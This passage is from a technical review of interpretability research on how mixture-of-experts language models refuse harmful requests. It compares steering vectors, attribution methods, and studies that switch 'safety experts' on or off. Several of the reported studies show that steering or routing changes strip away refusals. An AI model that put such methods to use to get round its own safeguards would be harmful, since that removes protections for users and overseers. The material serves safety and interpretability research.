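Each reported percentage is the success rate with an expert's vector divided by the success rate with the layer-level vector. But the models answer some harmful requests without steering, and the percentages include those answers as part of the effect. For Mixtral without a system prompt, the fixed-location single-expert vector "recovered" 49 percent of a layer-level rate of 0.92, which is 0.45. The unsteered model's success rate was already 0.46, so the vector didn't increase the number of answers.

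A better measure subtracts the baseline from both rates:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{x - b}{A - b}$$

Here $x$ is the success rate with the expert's vector, $A$ the rate with the layer-level vector, and $b$ the rate without steering. For Mixtral, the formula gives $(0.45 - 0.46)/(0.92 - 0.46) \approx -0.02$, or −2 percent. For gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, it gives $(0.65 - 0.10)/(0.94 - 0.10) \approx 0.65$, slightly below the reported 69 percent because that model's baseline is low.

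| Model | System prompt | Free location, reported | Free location, corrected | Fixed location, reported | Fixed location, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 78% | 75% | 69% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Brief instruction to refuse | 112% | 112% | 53% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Longer safety guidelines | 34% | 34% | 16% | 16% |
| Mixtral | None | 96% | 91% | 49% | −2% |
| Mixtral | Brief instruction to refuse | 27% | 19% | 9% | −1% |
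| Mixtral | Longer safety guidelines | 94% | 93% | 1% | −7% |
| OLMoE | None | 101% | 104% | 97% | 88% |
| OLMoE | Brief instruction to refuse | 84% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE | Longer safety guidelines | 81% | 56% | 95% | 88% |

The correction lowers the single-expert averages from 78 to about 73 percent with a free location, and from 54 to about 44 percent with a fixed one. It also makes the differences between models clearer. At the fixed location, a single expert's vector achieved nearly the full layer-level effect in OLMoE and none of it in Mixtral, so the three-model average describes neither model well. The figures for OLMoE without a system prompt are the least certain because steering could add only 26 answers out of 100, so a single answer changes the corrected share by about 4 points.

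A single expert's vector can reduce refusals without adding coherent answers. Pooled over the three system prompts, the fixed-location single-expert vector cut Mixtral's refusals from 80 to 48 percent, and nearly all of the lost refusals became non-responses, meaning incoherent or evasive text. In gpt-oss-20b, only 3 percent of outputs were still refusals, but 59 percent were non-responses, many of which contained fragments of the model's reasoning about the request. Testing a random vector of the same size would show how much of this effect is general damage to the model.

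### Whether safety prompts shift refusal to attention

The fixed-location vectors looked much weaker with safety-related system prompts. Marbut and colleagues report a fall from 76 percent without a system prompt to 46 percent with one, although the results in their main table average 49 percent with one. They hypothesize that refusal has two pathways. Experts would hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, and attention would produce refusals based on a system prompt's instructions, because it brings in information from earlier tokens. They note that testing this would require isolating the attention block's contribution.

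The baseline correction removes much of the evidence for this hypothesis. Mixtral and OLMoE answer more harmful requests without a system prompt than with one, so the reported percentages are most inflated in that condition. After correction, adding a safety prompt lowers the average from 55 to 41 percent for the fixed-location vectors and from 83 to 67 percent for the free-location ones. These drops are similar, so a safety prompt no longer seems to weaken the fixed-location vectors more than the others.

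The corrected fixed-location average falls from 76 to 48 percent in gpt-oss-20b and from 17 to 4 percent in Mixtral, but it hardly changes in OLMoE (73 to 72 percent).

Another problem with the argument for attention is that experts in earlier layers could supply whatever is missing from the expert vectors just as well as attention could. The layer-level vector comes from the whole residual stream, which includes the outputs of experts in every earlier layer.

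### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied why a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. It used Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, and all but the first use experts, selecting 6 of 128 for each token in addition to a shared expert. The test prompts were 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English and five Indian languages. All the interventions aimed to increase refusals.

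The model represents harm similarly in all six languages. Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each language from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In a middle layer, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a similarity of about 0.95 with one another. A probe on the same layer identified the language 40 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent near the input and 17 percent by chance.

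Kompella and Mahajan's results suggest that differences in detecting harm may contribute to the gap between languages, although they conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages, so harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in English. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

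At the point where the model gives its verdict, the difference between activations from refusals and activations from answers was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10). Its length grew steadily from 2.2 in an early layer to 81.7 in the last one. On this account, the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal much later, along a different direction.

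Refusal can depend on detected harm even when the cosine between their directions is near zero, because a later block can read one direction and write along another. The large difference in the last layers may arise only because refusals and answers use different words, since the residual stream near the output mainly encodes the next word. This would explain why steering along the late refusal direction changed at most one of five test cases.

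The harm direction was much more effective. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95 percent confidence interval 50 to 78 percent) and 4 percent of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 percent of cases.

Adding the harm direction during a single forward pass didn't make the model more likely to output a refusal word. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the refusal develops over the course of generation. However, the log-probability of a refusal word without steering was about −38, so the word was practically impossible at that position. If the model was about to start its reasoning, no realistic amount of steering would have made it refuse there.

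### Two ways to attribute a refusal to a block

Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to estimate which blocks write the refusal. Direct logit attribution starts from the score, or logit, that the model gives to a refusal word. If $u$ is the direction that the model uses to read out that word, the logit is the dot product of $u$ with the final residual stream. The stream is a sum of block outputs, so the logit splits into one term per block. Leaving aside the final normalisation,

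$$z = u \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_{b} u \cdot \Delta r_b$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta r_b$ is the output of block $b$. Each term counts only what a block writes directly along $u$. It ignores any effect that the block has by changing what later blocks do.

Gradient-times-activation includes those indirect effects. It measures how much the logit would change if the block's output changed slightly, and multiplies that rate by the output itself:

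$$\text{attribution}_b = \nabla_{\Delta r_b} z \cdot \Delta r_b$$

The result estimates how much the logit would fall if someone removed the block.

Suppose an attention block writes $(1, 0)$ into a two-number residual stream. A later MoE block reads the first number and writes three times its value into the second. The refusal logit equals the second number, so it is 3. Direct attribution gives the attention block 0 and the MoE block 3. Gradient-times-activation gives each block 3, because the attention block affects the logit through the MoE block. These attributions sum to 6, twice the logit.

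The gradient method can also miss a cause. If the MoE block writes six times the first number, capped at 3, it still writes 3. A slight change to the attention output then has no effect, so the attention block gets an attribution of 0, even though removing it would lower the logit from 3 to 0.

The dense model Qwen3-8B provides a real example of an indirect effect. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, that help turn detected content into refusal. The strongest candidate for triggering this process contributed less than 1 percent of the direct attribution and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads, so direct attribution alone would have overlooked it. Yet disabling it reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

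In Sarvam-30B, the two methods agree on the last layer but not on the one before it:

| Block | Direct logit attribution | Gradient-times-activation |
|---|---|---|
| MoE block, second-to-last layer | −3.0 | Near 0 |
| Attention block, last layer | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| MoE block, last layer | +2.5 | +9.5 |

Both methods indicate that the last MoE block pushes towards refusal and the last attention block pushes against it. In the second-to-last layer, direct attribution shows a strong push against refusal, but the gradient method shows almost none. The methods may differ because the last layer cancels most of what the earlier block writes, so removing that block would make little difference.

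The sizes of the attributions are less reliable than their signs. The last MoE block has no later blocks through which it could have an indirect effect, so the two methods should give it similar values, apart from how they treat the final normalisation. But one value is nearly four times the other, and Kompella and Mahajan don't explain why.

### What happened when the researchers changed these blocks

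Attribution only estimates the effect of changing a block, so Kompella and Mahajan also changed several blocks. For each change, they counted the harmful requests that the model had previously answered but now refused. They used perplexity on English Wikipedia text to measure how much each change reduced fluency.

| Change | Missed refusals recovered | Perplexity relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
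| Damp the last attention block moderately | 54% | 1.09 |
| Damp it more strongly | 37% | 1.92 |
| Amplify the last MoE block | 50% of 6 prompts, with degraded output | 2.16 |
| Amplify the last shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit or remove a small group of attention heads | 0 to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Moderate damping recovered about half of the missed refusals with little loss in performance, and the model wrongly refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. This supports the claim that the attention block suppresses refusal. Damping a different attention block by the same amount, as a control, would show whether the effect is specific to this one. The perplexity test used English text, so the loss could be larger in Indian languages.

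The evidence that the last MoE block writes the refusal is weaker. Amplifying the block pushed the model's activations outside their normal range, and the study tested this on only six prompts. Normal refusals could also depend on a block even if amplifying it doesn't increase them. Removing the block's contribution along the refusal direction would be a more direct test, but Kompella and Mahajan limited themselves to increasing refusals, and this would reduce them.

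Editing or removing small groups of attention heads had no measurable effect, but most outputs in that test ended before it was clear whether the model would answer or refuse.

Routing may also help explain the gap between languages. In each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English and each Indian language had five to seven of these experts in common in a middle layer, but at most two in the last layer, about what chance would give. They suggest that each language uses different experts to turn the shared harm signal into a refusal. But the overlap would also be close to chance if no expert in the last layer reliably tracked harm, because each list would then be mostly noise.

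### What recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the study on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model again answered more harmful requests in the Indian languages (28 percent) than in English (7 percent). Using gradient-times-activation, they again found a late MoE block that pushed towards refusal (+10.2) and, several layers earlier, an attention block that pushed against it (−10.2). Direct attribution gave attention almost no role, as would be expected if the attention block acts mainly through later blocks.

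The attribution pattern recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the interventions carried over less well. Amplifying a group of MoE blocks raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points to 59 percent, and stronger amplification broke the model's output. Damping the opposing attention block left perplexity unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how many refusals this recovered, so there is no evidence that it makes the model refuse more often.

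Kompella and Mahajan attribute the difference to Sarvam-30B's shared expert. They say that it can increase refusals with little collateral damage, which a model without a shared expert can't match. Their table contradicts this, because amplifying Sarvam-30B's shared expert recovered no refusals and multiplied perplexity by nearly 24. *SEAL* (2026) also gives little reason to treat shared experts as the main location of safety behaviour. It reports safety-related neurons in both kinds of expert in four MoE models, with a density in shared experts 63 to 89 percent of that in routed experts.

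This check used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the check can't show whether refusal develops during generation in MoE models generally.

### Harm features as one condition among several

A component is necessary for refusal if removing it stops refusals, and sufficient if adding it causes them. The harm features that COAI Research found in gpt-oss-20b are necessary but not sufficient.

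Combining two signals could produce this result. Let $h$ be 1 if the harm features are active and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be a second signal, such as whether the user is asking for help instead of merely mentioning a dangerous subject. If the model refuses when $h + c$ exceeds 1.5, removing the harm features prevents refusal, and setting $h$ to 1 on a harmless prompt does not cause it. But raising $h$ to 2 would cause a refusal even when $c$ is zero. COAI Research added the features at high strength and still saw no refusals, so a product $h \times c$ fits better than a sum, because $h$ has no effect on the product while $c$ is zero.

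The Sarvam-30B results are consistent with this. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse many harmful requests that it had previously answered, but very few harmless ones, so refusal still seems to have required something in the harmful requests themselves. Neither study identifies this second signal, which might come from attention, other experts or the reasoning trace.

Removing a group of features can show that refusal depends on them without showing why. The model may no longer detect harm, or the removal may have damaged something else that refusal needs. To tell these apart, a researcher could check whether the model still describes the request as harmful when asked.

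The last layers of gpt-oss-20b may resemble those of Sarvam-30B. COAI Research reports that steering the final layer of gpt-oss-20b has no effect on refusal, and that this layer reverses much of the safety signal that earlier layers built up. It attributes the reversal to the model preparing its output. The attention block that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B could also be preparing output, rather than specifically holding back refusals. COAI's announcement doesn't say whether attention or experts cause the reversal in gpt-oss-20b.

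### Components of refusal in dense models

The closest dense-model counterpart to these studies is *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, by Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026). They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks in four models, instead of from the whole residual stream. Removing it from 10 to 13 blocks per model, or 28 to 48 percent of those they considered, was enough to reproduce 88 to 101 percent of the full effect.

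Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction in all four dense models. But 32 of the 45 blocks selected across the models were feed-forward blocks, which typically contributed less individually. Dense models therefore use both kinds of block to build the refusal direction, so if an MoE model's refusals depend on attention and on many experts, its architecture isn't necessarily the reason.

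One of the four models, Qwen3-4B, is the dense counterpart of Qwen3-30B-A3B by active parameters. Attention and feed-forward blocks appear to have opposite roles in the two models. In Qwen3-4B, attention contributes most to refusal and two feed-forward blocks counteract it, while in Qwen3-30B-A3B an MoE block produces the refusal and attention counteracts it. However, Siu and colleagues measured contributions to a direction in the middle of the model, and Kompella and Mahajan measured contributions to a word at the output, so the same model could show both patterns. Applying both methods to both models would show whether the two models really differ.

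Attention can also oppose refusal in dense models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used probes to track the tendency to refuse through the reasoning traces of several reasoning models. In models with weak safety training, this tendency stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, and disabling 3 percent of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10 percent. The opposing attention block in Sarvam-30B may therefore have more to do with reasoning training than with experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B was not reasoning, however, so its opposing attention block needs another explanation.

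In dense models too, changing one head or a few often has little effect on refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced one head's output on a prompt that the model refused with its output on a similar prompt that the model answered. This reversed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones. When Frank disabled the candidate trigger head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Disabling a band of heads in the same layer left 28 refusals, and disabling 26 heads across several layers left 18. So the fact that editing small groups of heads failed in Sarvam-30B is not evidence that MoE models distribute refusal more widely than dense ones.

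The literature may overstate the role of attention because some studies examine nothing else. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) leaves out feed-forward blocks, partly because their nonlinear functions make exact attribution difficult, and Yin and colleagues also focus on attention heads. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tests both and allows for refusal circuits in which feed-forward blocks matter more than attention heads. It links the kind of circuit to the post-training method. A dense model and an MoE model from different developers could therefore rely on different components for refusal because their developers used different post-training methods.

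*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Zamba2, a model that combines attention with recurrent Mamba blocks. Suppressing a refusal direction in the Mamba blocks had an effect in 93.3 percent of cases. Suppressing it in the attention output had an effect in 16.7 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for a control. An earlier analysis had concluded that refusal control in this model was weak, but it looked only at attention. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also has recurrent layers, so a study that compared only its experts and standard attention could miss the main source of its refusals.

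## Experts associated with safety

Other researchers have gone further than the studies in the previous section by switching experts off, and some conclude that refusal in MoE models depends on a small number of "safety experts". The term can mean an expert that the router selects more often on harmful prompts, one that the model needs to refuse, or one whose output contains a direction that changes refusal. An expert can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

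### Selection, necessity and direction

Selection is the easiest to measure. Marbut and colleagues counted how often each expert $e$ had the highest router score in its layer, and compared harmful with harmless prompts:

$$f_e(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\text{tokens in } \mathcal{D} \text{ for which } e \text{ ranks first}}{\text{all tokens in } \mathcal{D}}, \qquad \text{diff}_e = f_e(\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}) - f_e(\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}})$$

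They used the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, or 1,000 tokens per set. An expert that ranked first on 300 of the harmful tokens and 50 of the harmless ones would have a difference of $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$. That would make it a safety-associated expert but wouldn't explain why the router ranks it first more often on harmful prompts.

To show that a model needs a particular expert to refuse requests, researchers have to disable that expert and find that refusals fall while other abilities survive. They also have to disable other experts, from similar layers and used about as often, and find a smaller drop in refusals. Even then, the test compares the expert with its replacement, because the router selects the next-ranked expert instead. If two experts do the same job and usually rank next to each other, disabling either one changes little, so the test misses both.

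Steering with a vector computed from the expert's output provides evidence about direction. Repeating the test with vectors from randomly chosen experts shows whether the effect is specific to that expert.

Suppose a model contains experts A, B and C. Expert A handles words about weapons, so it has a large frequency difference, but switching it off doesn't affect refusals. Expert B runs equally often on every prompt, so its frequency difference is zero. But it pushes towards refusal only when its input carries a harm signal, and switching it off stops refusals. Expert C hardly ever runs and plays no part in refusals, but its output would reflect the harm signal if it did run. A vector computed by forcing it to run, the method Marbut and colleagues used, could therefore still steer refusals.

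### Detecting harm and controlling the response

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEX*, separate experts that detect harmful content from experts that control the response. They recorded which experts four MoE models used on plain harmful requests, on jailbreak versions of the same requests (reworded to get past the model's refusals), and on benign requests. Frequencies from a single sample of prompts can be unreliable, so they drew $K$ samples from each group, listed the $N$ most frequently selected experts in each sample, and kept only the experts on every list:

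$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\big(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $p(e \mid X^{(k)})$ is the share of tokens in sample $k$ that used expert $e$. Experts on the list for both plain and jailbreak requests count as detectors, because both kinds of request contain harmful content. Experts on the list for plain requests but not for jailbreaks count as controllers, because only the plain requests usually lead to refusals.

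Neither definition uses the benign requests, so an expert that runs often on any English text would be on both lists for harmful requests and count as a detector. Jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in wording, so an expert could count as a controller only because it handles the plainer wording. Lai and colleagues report that routing on benign requests resembled routing on plain harmful ones, as one would expect if many of the listed experts do general work.

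Lai and colleagues checked the detectors by training a linear probe on each expert's output to tell harmful from benign prompts. These probes consistently beat probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. But they don't report matching the random experts to the detectors by how often the router selects them, and an expert that processes more of a prompt's tokens may give a better probe whatever its role.

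To check the controllers, they prevented the router from selecting them and counted refusals of plain harmful requests.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | −22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | −22.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | −20.8 |
| Mixtral | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | −19.6 |

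The drop is striking because twelve experts are only 0.2 percent of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Still, the model kept about three quarters of its refusals, so most of its refusal behaviour doesn't depend on those twelve. The result for the two Mixtral experts is less striking, because an average Mixtral expert runs on a quarter of all tokens and these two were among the most used.

Lai and colleagues report no comparison with disabling random experts and no test of general ability, so the lower refusal rate could partly reflect damaged output instead of willing answers. When they chose experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without requiring stability across samples, they got a group of 15, and disabling it lowered refusals by only 7.0 points. As a partial control, this shows that disabling a group of frequently used experts doesn't always cause a 22-point drop, but it is only one alternative group and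 may share members with the original twelve. Disabling many random groups, matched for layer and frequency of use, would give a much better estimate of the drop to expect by chance.

### Favouring and suppressing experts

Pairing the prompts removes some of the ambiguity about why an expert runs more often. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, did this for six MoE models, using a method they call SteerMoE. Both texts in a pair contained the same harmful request. One continued with a stock refusal, such as an apology, and the other with a harmful answer. For each expert $i$, they calculated the difference

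$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

where $A_i$ is the number of response tokens that used the expert, $N$ is the total number of response tokens, and the superscripts 1 and 2 stand for refusals and harmful answers. Unlike Marbut and colleagues, they counted every selected expert, not just the one with the highest score.

Both texts contain the same request, so its topic can't explain a difference in which experts run, but the wording of the response can. Of the 50 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B most strongly associated with refusals, 45 ran on the word "Sorry". Some of these experts may process apologies rather than refusals. A researcher could check by counting how often they run on sentences that apologize without refusing anything, such as "Sorry I'm late".

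Fayyaz and colleagues then raised or lowered the router scores of the experts with the largest differences. They tested with 100 harmful prompts from a red-teaming competition, and the table gives the share of responses that a safety classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Steered towards unsafe | Unsteered | Steered towards safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 39% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% | 98% | 100% |
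| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| OLMoE | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Routing changes removed more than a third of the safe responses in Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B but almost none in gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen result involved several hundred experts, so it doesn't support the idea that a dozen experts hold most of the model's safety behaviour. Steering towards safety could help little on these prompts because five of the six models already gave safe responses at least 98 percent of the time. The largest gain was on a set of jailbreak prompts, where Qwen3-30B-A3B's safe responses rose from 7 to 27 percent. These percentages count all safe responses, including those that aren't refusals.

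The measured cost was small. Fluency, as rated by another language model, stayed at 96 or more out of 100, and every model still complied with all 100 harmless instructions in a separate test. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test knowledge or mathematics after safety steering, and the preprint has no control with random experts. (A later version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.)

They used the same method to make models rely on a supplied document instead of their own knowledge. The paired texts were questions with and without the passage that answers them, and the count covered only the question's tokens. They steered this behaviour, which they call faithfulness, only towards the document. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved on all five tests. For example, its score for noticing contradictions between documents rose from 28 to 45 percent.

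With steering, Mixtral's accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent on questions about deliberately false statements, but fell from 49 to 28 percent on questions that the passage didn't answer and from 95 to 88 percent on an ordinary reading test. Steering may have made Mixtral more likely to take an answer from the passage whether or not it contained one. If so, "faithfulness" is too narrow a label for the steered experts, and a label such as "safety" could be too narrow for the same reason.

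In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) modified the behaviour of a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1, while it was running. Marbut and colleagues group this work with SAFEX and SteerMoE as evidence that forcing or suppressing experts can control behaviour to some degree. They report that such interventions bypass refusals 20 to 40 percent of the time for most methods, datasets and models. That range summarises several studies, so it isn't an estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing the selected experts with random ones is especially valuable in that model because there are so many experts to search.

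### Learning which routing changes matter

Te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the best control with random experts in *MASCing*. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's behaviour from its router scores in every layer and for every prompt token, instead of comparing frequencies. They then used this network to choose which experts' scores to raise or lower, and applied the same adjustments to every prompt.

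They tested three behaviours in up to seven MoE models: giving only safe responses during a multi-turn jailbreak, answering requests for adult content, and declining to take sides on political questions. For adult content and politics, the training examples for both outcomes included prompts from the same domain. The network therefore had to distinguish adult-content requests that the model refused from those it answered, rather than just recognise the topic. This guards against confusing topic with refusal better than comparing harmful and harmless prompts does.

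| Behaviour | Models | Success before | Success after | Unwanted effect, in points | General ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses during a multi-turn jailbreak | 7 | 52.5% | 83.9% | 3.3 more benign prompts refused | −3.8 |
| Answering adult-content requests | 4 | 52.6% | 82.0% | 2.7 more unrelated harmful requests answered | −3.9 |
| Taking no political position | 4 | 31.8% | 75.4% | 2.5 more harmless questions declined | −3.8 |

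General ability is the average accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE had the largest losses, of 5.3 and 5.2 points. They use only two experts per token, so each swap has a larger effect. The unwanted effects are small partly because te Lintelo and colleagues rejected any setting that raised them by more than 5 points on a separate set of prompts.

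As a control, the researchers applied the same adjustments to other experts, either within the same layers or anywhere in the model. They tested this on Phi-3.5-MoE and a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that doesn't write out its reasoning, and averaged the results over three random placements.

| Behaviour | Model | Unsteered | Chosen experts | Random experts in the same layers | Random experts anywhere |
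|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6% | 80.8% | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| Safe responses | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2% | 89.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Adult content | Phi-3.5-MoE | 61.2% | 93.0% | 57.6% | 52.1% |
| Adult content | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.2% | 67.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% |
| No political position | Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3% | 78.1% | 58.9% | 33.8% |
| No political position | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.2% | 84.3% | 27.6% | 19.4% |

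In the tests of safe responses and adult content, steering random experts did slightly worse than no steering. The effect on refusal therefore depends on which experts are steered, not just on how much the steering disturbs the router. Political neutrality in Phi-3.5-MoE is an exception, since steering random experts in the right layers produced more than half of the effect.

The comparison still somewhat favours the chosen experts, because their adjustments came from an optimisation and then a search for the best strength, while the random placements used that same strength without a search of their own. However, random placements would have to improve by 35 or 40 points to close the gap.

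This control doesn't show that any particular expert is necessary for refusal. The adjustments raise some experts' scores and lower others', so an effect on refusal might come from the experts the router adds or from those it drops. Researchers would have to apply the increases and decreases separately to distinguish these effects.

Te Lintelo and colleagues also tested the effect of token order, which frequency counts ignore. When they shuffled the tokens before training the prediction network, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 to 8.0 points, but the success rates of adjustments derived from it fell by 16.6 to 49.6 points. Their simplest network, which averaged over the tokens and applied a linear classifier, predicted the outcome for adult content in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 83.5 percent accuracy. Yet adjustments based on it raised the share of requests answered from 33.2 percent to only 35.1 percent.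 Routing can therefore predict refusal well without showing which experts to change, just as an accurate probe can make a poor steering vector.

They also ran SteerMoE on the multi-turn jailbreaks. It raised the average success rate from 52.5 to 58.4 percent, with no improvement in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 83.9 percent for their own method. Fayyaz and colleagues had tested SteerMoE on single requests, so the longer conversations may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that a difference in frequency is enough to find the experts that control refusal.

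### Whether frequency predicts a useful direction

Marbut and colleagues tested whether safety-associated experts provide better steering directions than other experts. As described in the previous section, a vector from a single well-chosen expert can reproduce much of the effect of a layer-level vector. If routing frequency identified such experts, researchers wouldn't need to test every expert.

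They first compared each expert's frequency difference with its refusal score, which measures how likely the model is to begin with a refusal after steering with that expert's vector. The rank correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across three models and three system prompts. A lower refusal score means steering worked better, so the correlations should be negative if the experts that activate more often on harmful prompts gave the best vectors, but six of the nine were positive. Within gpt-oss-20b, the correlation rose from −0.21 without a system prompt to 0.32 with a brief instruction to refuse.

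These correlations cover all the experts, most of which run about equally often on harmful and harmless prompts. The ranking of those experts is mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero even if the few experts with large differences are useful. Comparing those few directly with other experts is therefore more informative.

Marbut and colleagues also made that comparison, between experts with large frequency differences in either direction and a random selection of the rest. They steered with each expert's vector on 25 harmful prompts and generated the first 25 tokens of each response. Each cell shows the average share of prompts answered, with safety-associated experts first and random experts second.

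| Model | No system prompt | Brief instruction to refuse | Longer safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32% vs 12% | 20% vs 10% | 19% vs 13% |
| Mixtral | 25% vs 23% | 4% vs 21% | 6% vs 13% |
| OLMoE | 27% vs 28% | 33% vs 27% | 41% vs 41% |

The safety-associated experts had a statistically significant advantage over random experts only in gpt-oss-20b, where it held for all three system prompts ($p \le 0.02$). In Mixtral, random experts did better whenever a system prompt asked for safe behaviour. Marbut and colleagues conclude that routing frequency isn't a reliable guide to steering directions outside gpt-oss-20b.

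The OLMoE results may be weak evidence about refusal either way. Without steering or a system prompt, the model already answered 64 percent of harmful requests in the main test. After steering, it answered an average of 27 or 28 percent, which suggests that many of the vectors disrupted its answers instead of reducing its refusals. The prompts and response lengths differed between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A model that refuses almost everything gives a cleaner test, since any answer after steering is probably due to the vector. The two such cases, gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral with a safety prompt, gave opposite results.

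A separate check found the same mismatch. Marbut and colleagues took the layer where the layer-level vector worked best and identified the expert whose own vector was most similar to that vector. Depending on the system prompt, this expert ranked between 56th and 288th by frequency difference among the 768 experts in gpt-oss-20b, and between 134th and 269th among the 1,024 in OLMoE. In Mixtral it ranked 1st, 17th or 155th out of 256. An expert can evidently write along the refusal direction without running much more often on harmful prompts.

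Marbut and colleagues suggest that their count may find the experts that detect harm but miss those that control the response, because it covers only the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. A result from te Lintelo and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. They changed routing only while the model read the prompt, and in preliminary tests, also changing it during the answer didn't raise success. If changing routing on the prompt is enough to alter refusal, the experts that control refusal should also be active while the model reads the prompt. They may be selected just as often while their output changes, like expert B in the earlier example.

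In gpt-oss-20b, vectors from safety-associated experts steered better than vectors from random experts, but when Fayyaz and colleagues suppressed the experts associated with refusal, the share of safe responses fell only from 99 to 96 percent. The two teams counted expert activations on different tokens and probably picked partly different experts. Still, the results are consistent with those experts carrying a usable refusal direction while many other components can produce a refusal without them.

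### Why counting only the top expert exaggerates concentration

Maps of the frequency difference in gpt-oss-20b show a few experts that stand out and many that are neutral. Marbut and colleagues warn that this apparent concentration comes largely from counting only the highest-ranked expert. The model uses four of its 32 experts for each token, and those four together receive an average of 15 percent of the router's total probability, slightly more than the 12.5 percent they would get from a uniform router. After the model rescales the four weights to add up to 1, they range from about 0.26 to 0.24, so the top expert's weight is only 1.1 times the fourth's.

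Suppose that experts A and B are both among the four selected for every token. On harmful prompts, A ranks first with a weight of 0.26 and B ranks fourth with 0.24. On harmless prompts, their ranks and weights are swapped, so each weight changes by 0.02. Counting only the top expert gives A a frequency difference of 1 and B a difference of −1, the most extreme values possible. Counting all four gives both a difference of zero, because both run on every token.

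Marbut and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the frequency differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. In gpt-oss-20b, entropy rose by 38 percent when they counted all four experts per token. Averaging their figures for the other models in the same way gives a rise of about 44 percent in OLMoE and almost no change in Mixtral, whose differences were already widely spread. Part of any such rise is automatic, because counting four experts per token spreads the counts over more experts, so the nearly equal weights are the stronger argument.

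Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every selected expert, but their method treats an expert with a weight of 0.9 the same as one with a weight of 0.1. In a model like Mixtral, the two selected experts can differ that much. Adding up each expert's gate weights, instead of counting selections, would solve both problems.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest on which experts the router selects. Several teams, using different prompts and models, found experts that run more often on harmful prompts or during refusals. In the study by te Lintelo and colleagues, router scores predicted behaviour well even when the topic alone was not enough to predict it. In most studies of how often experts run, it remains uncertain whether the router is responding to harm, to the topic or to the words of a refusal.

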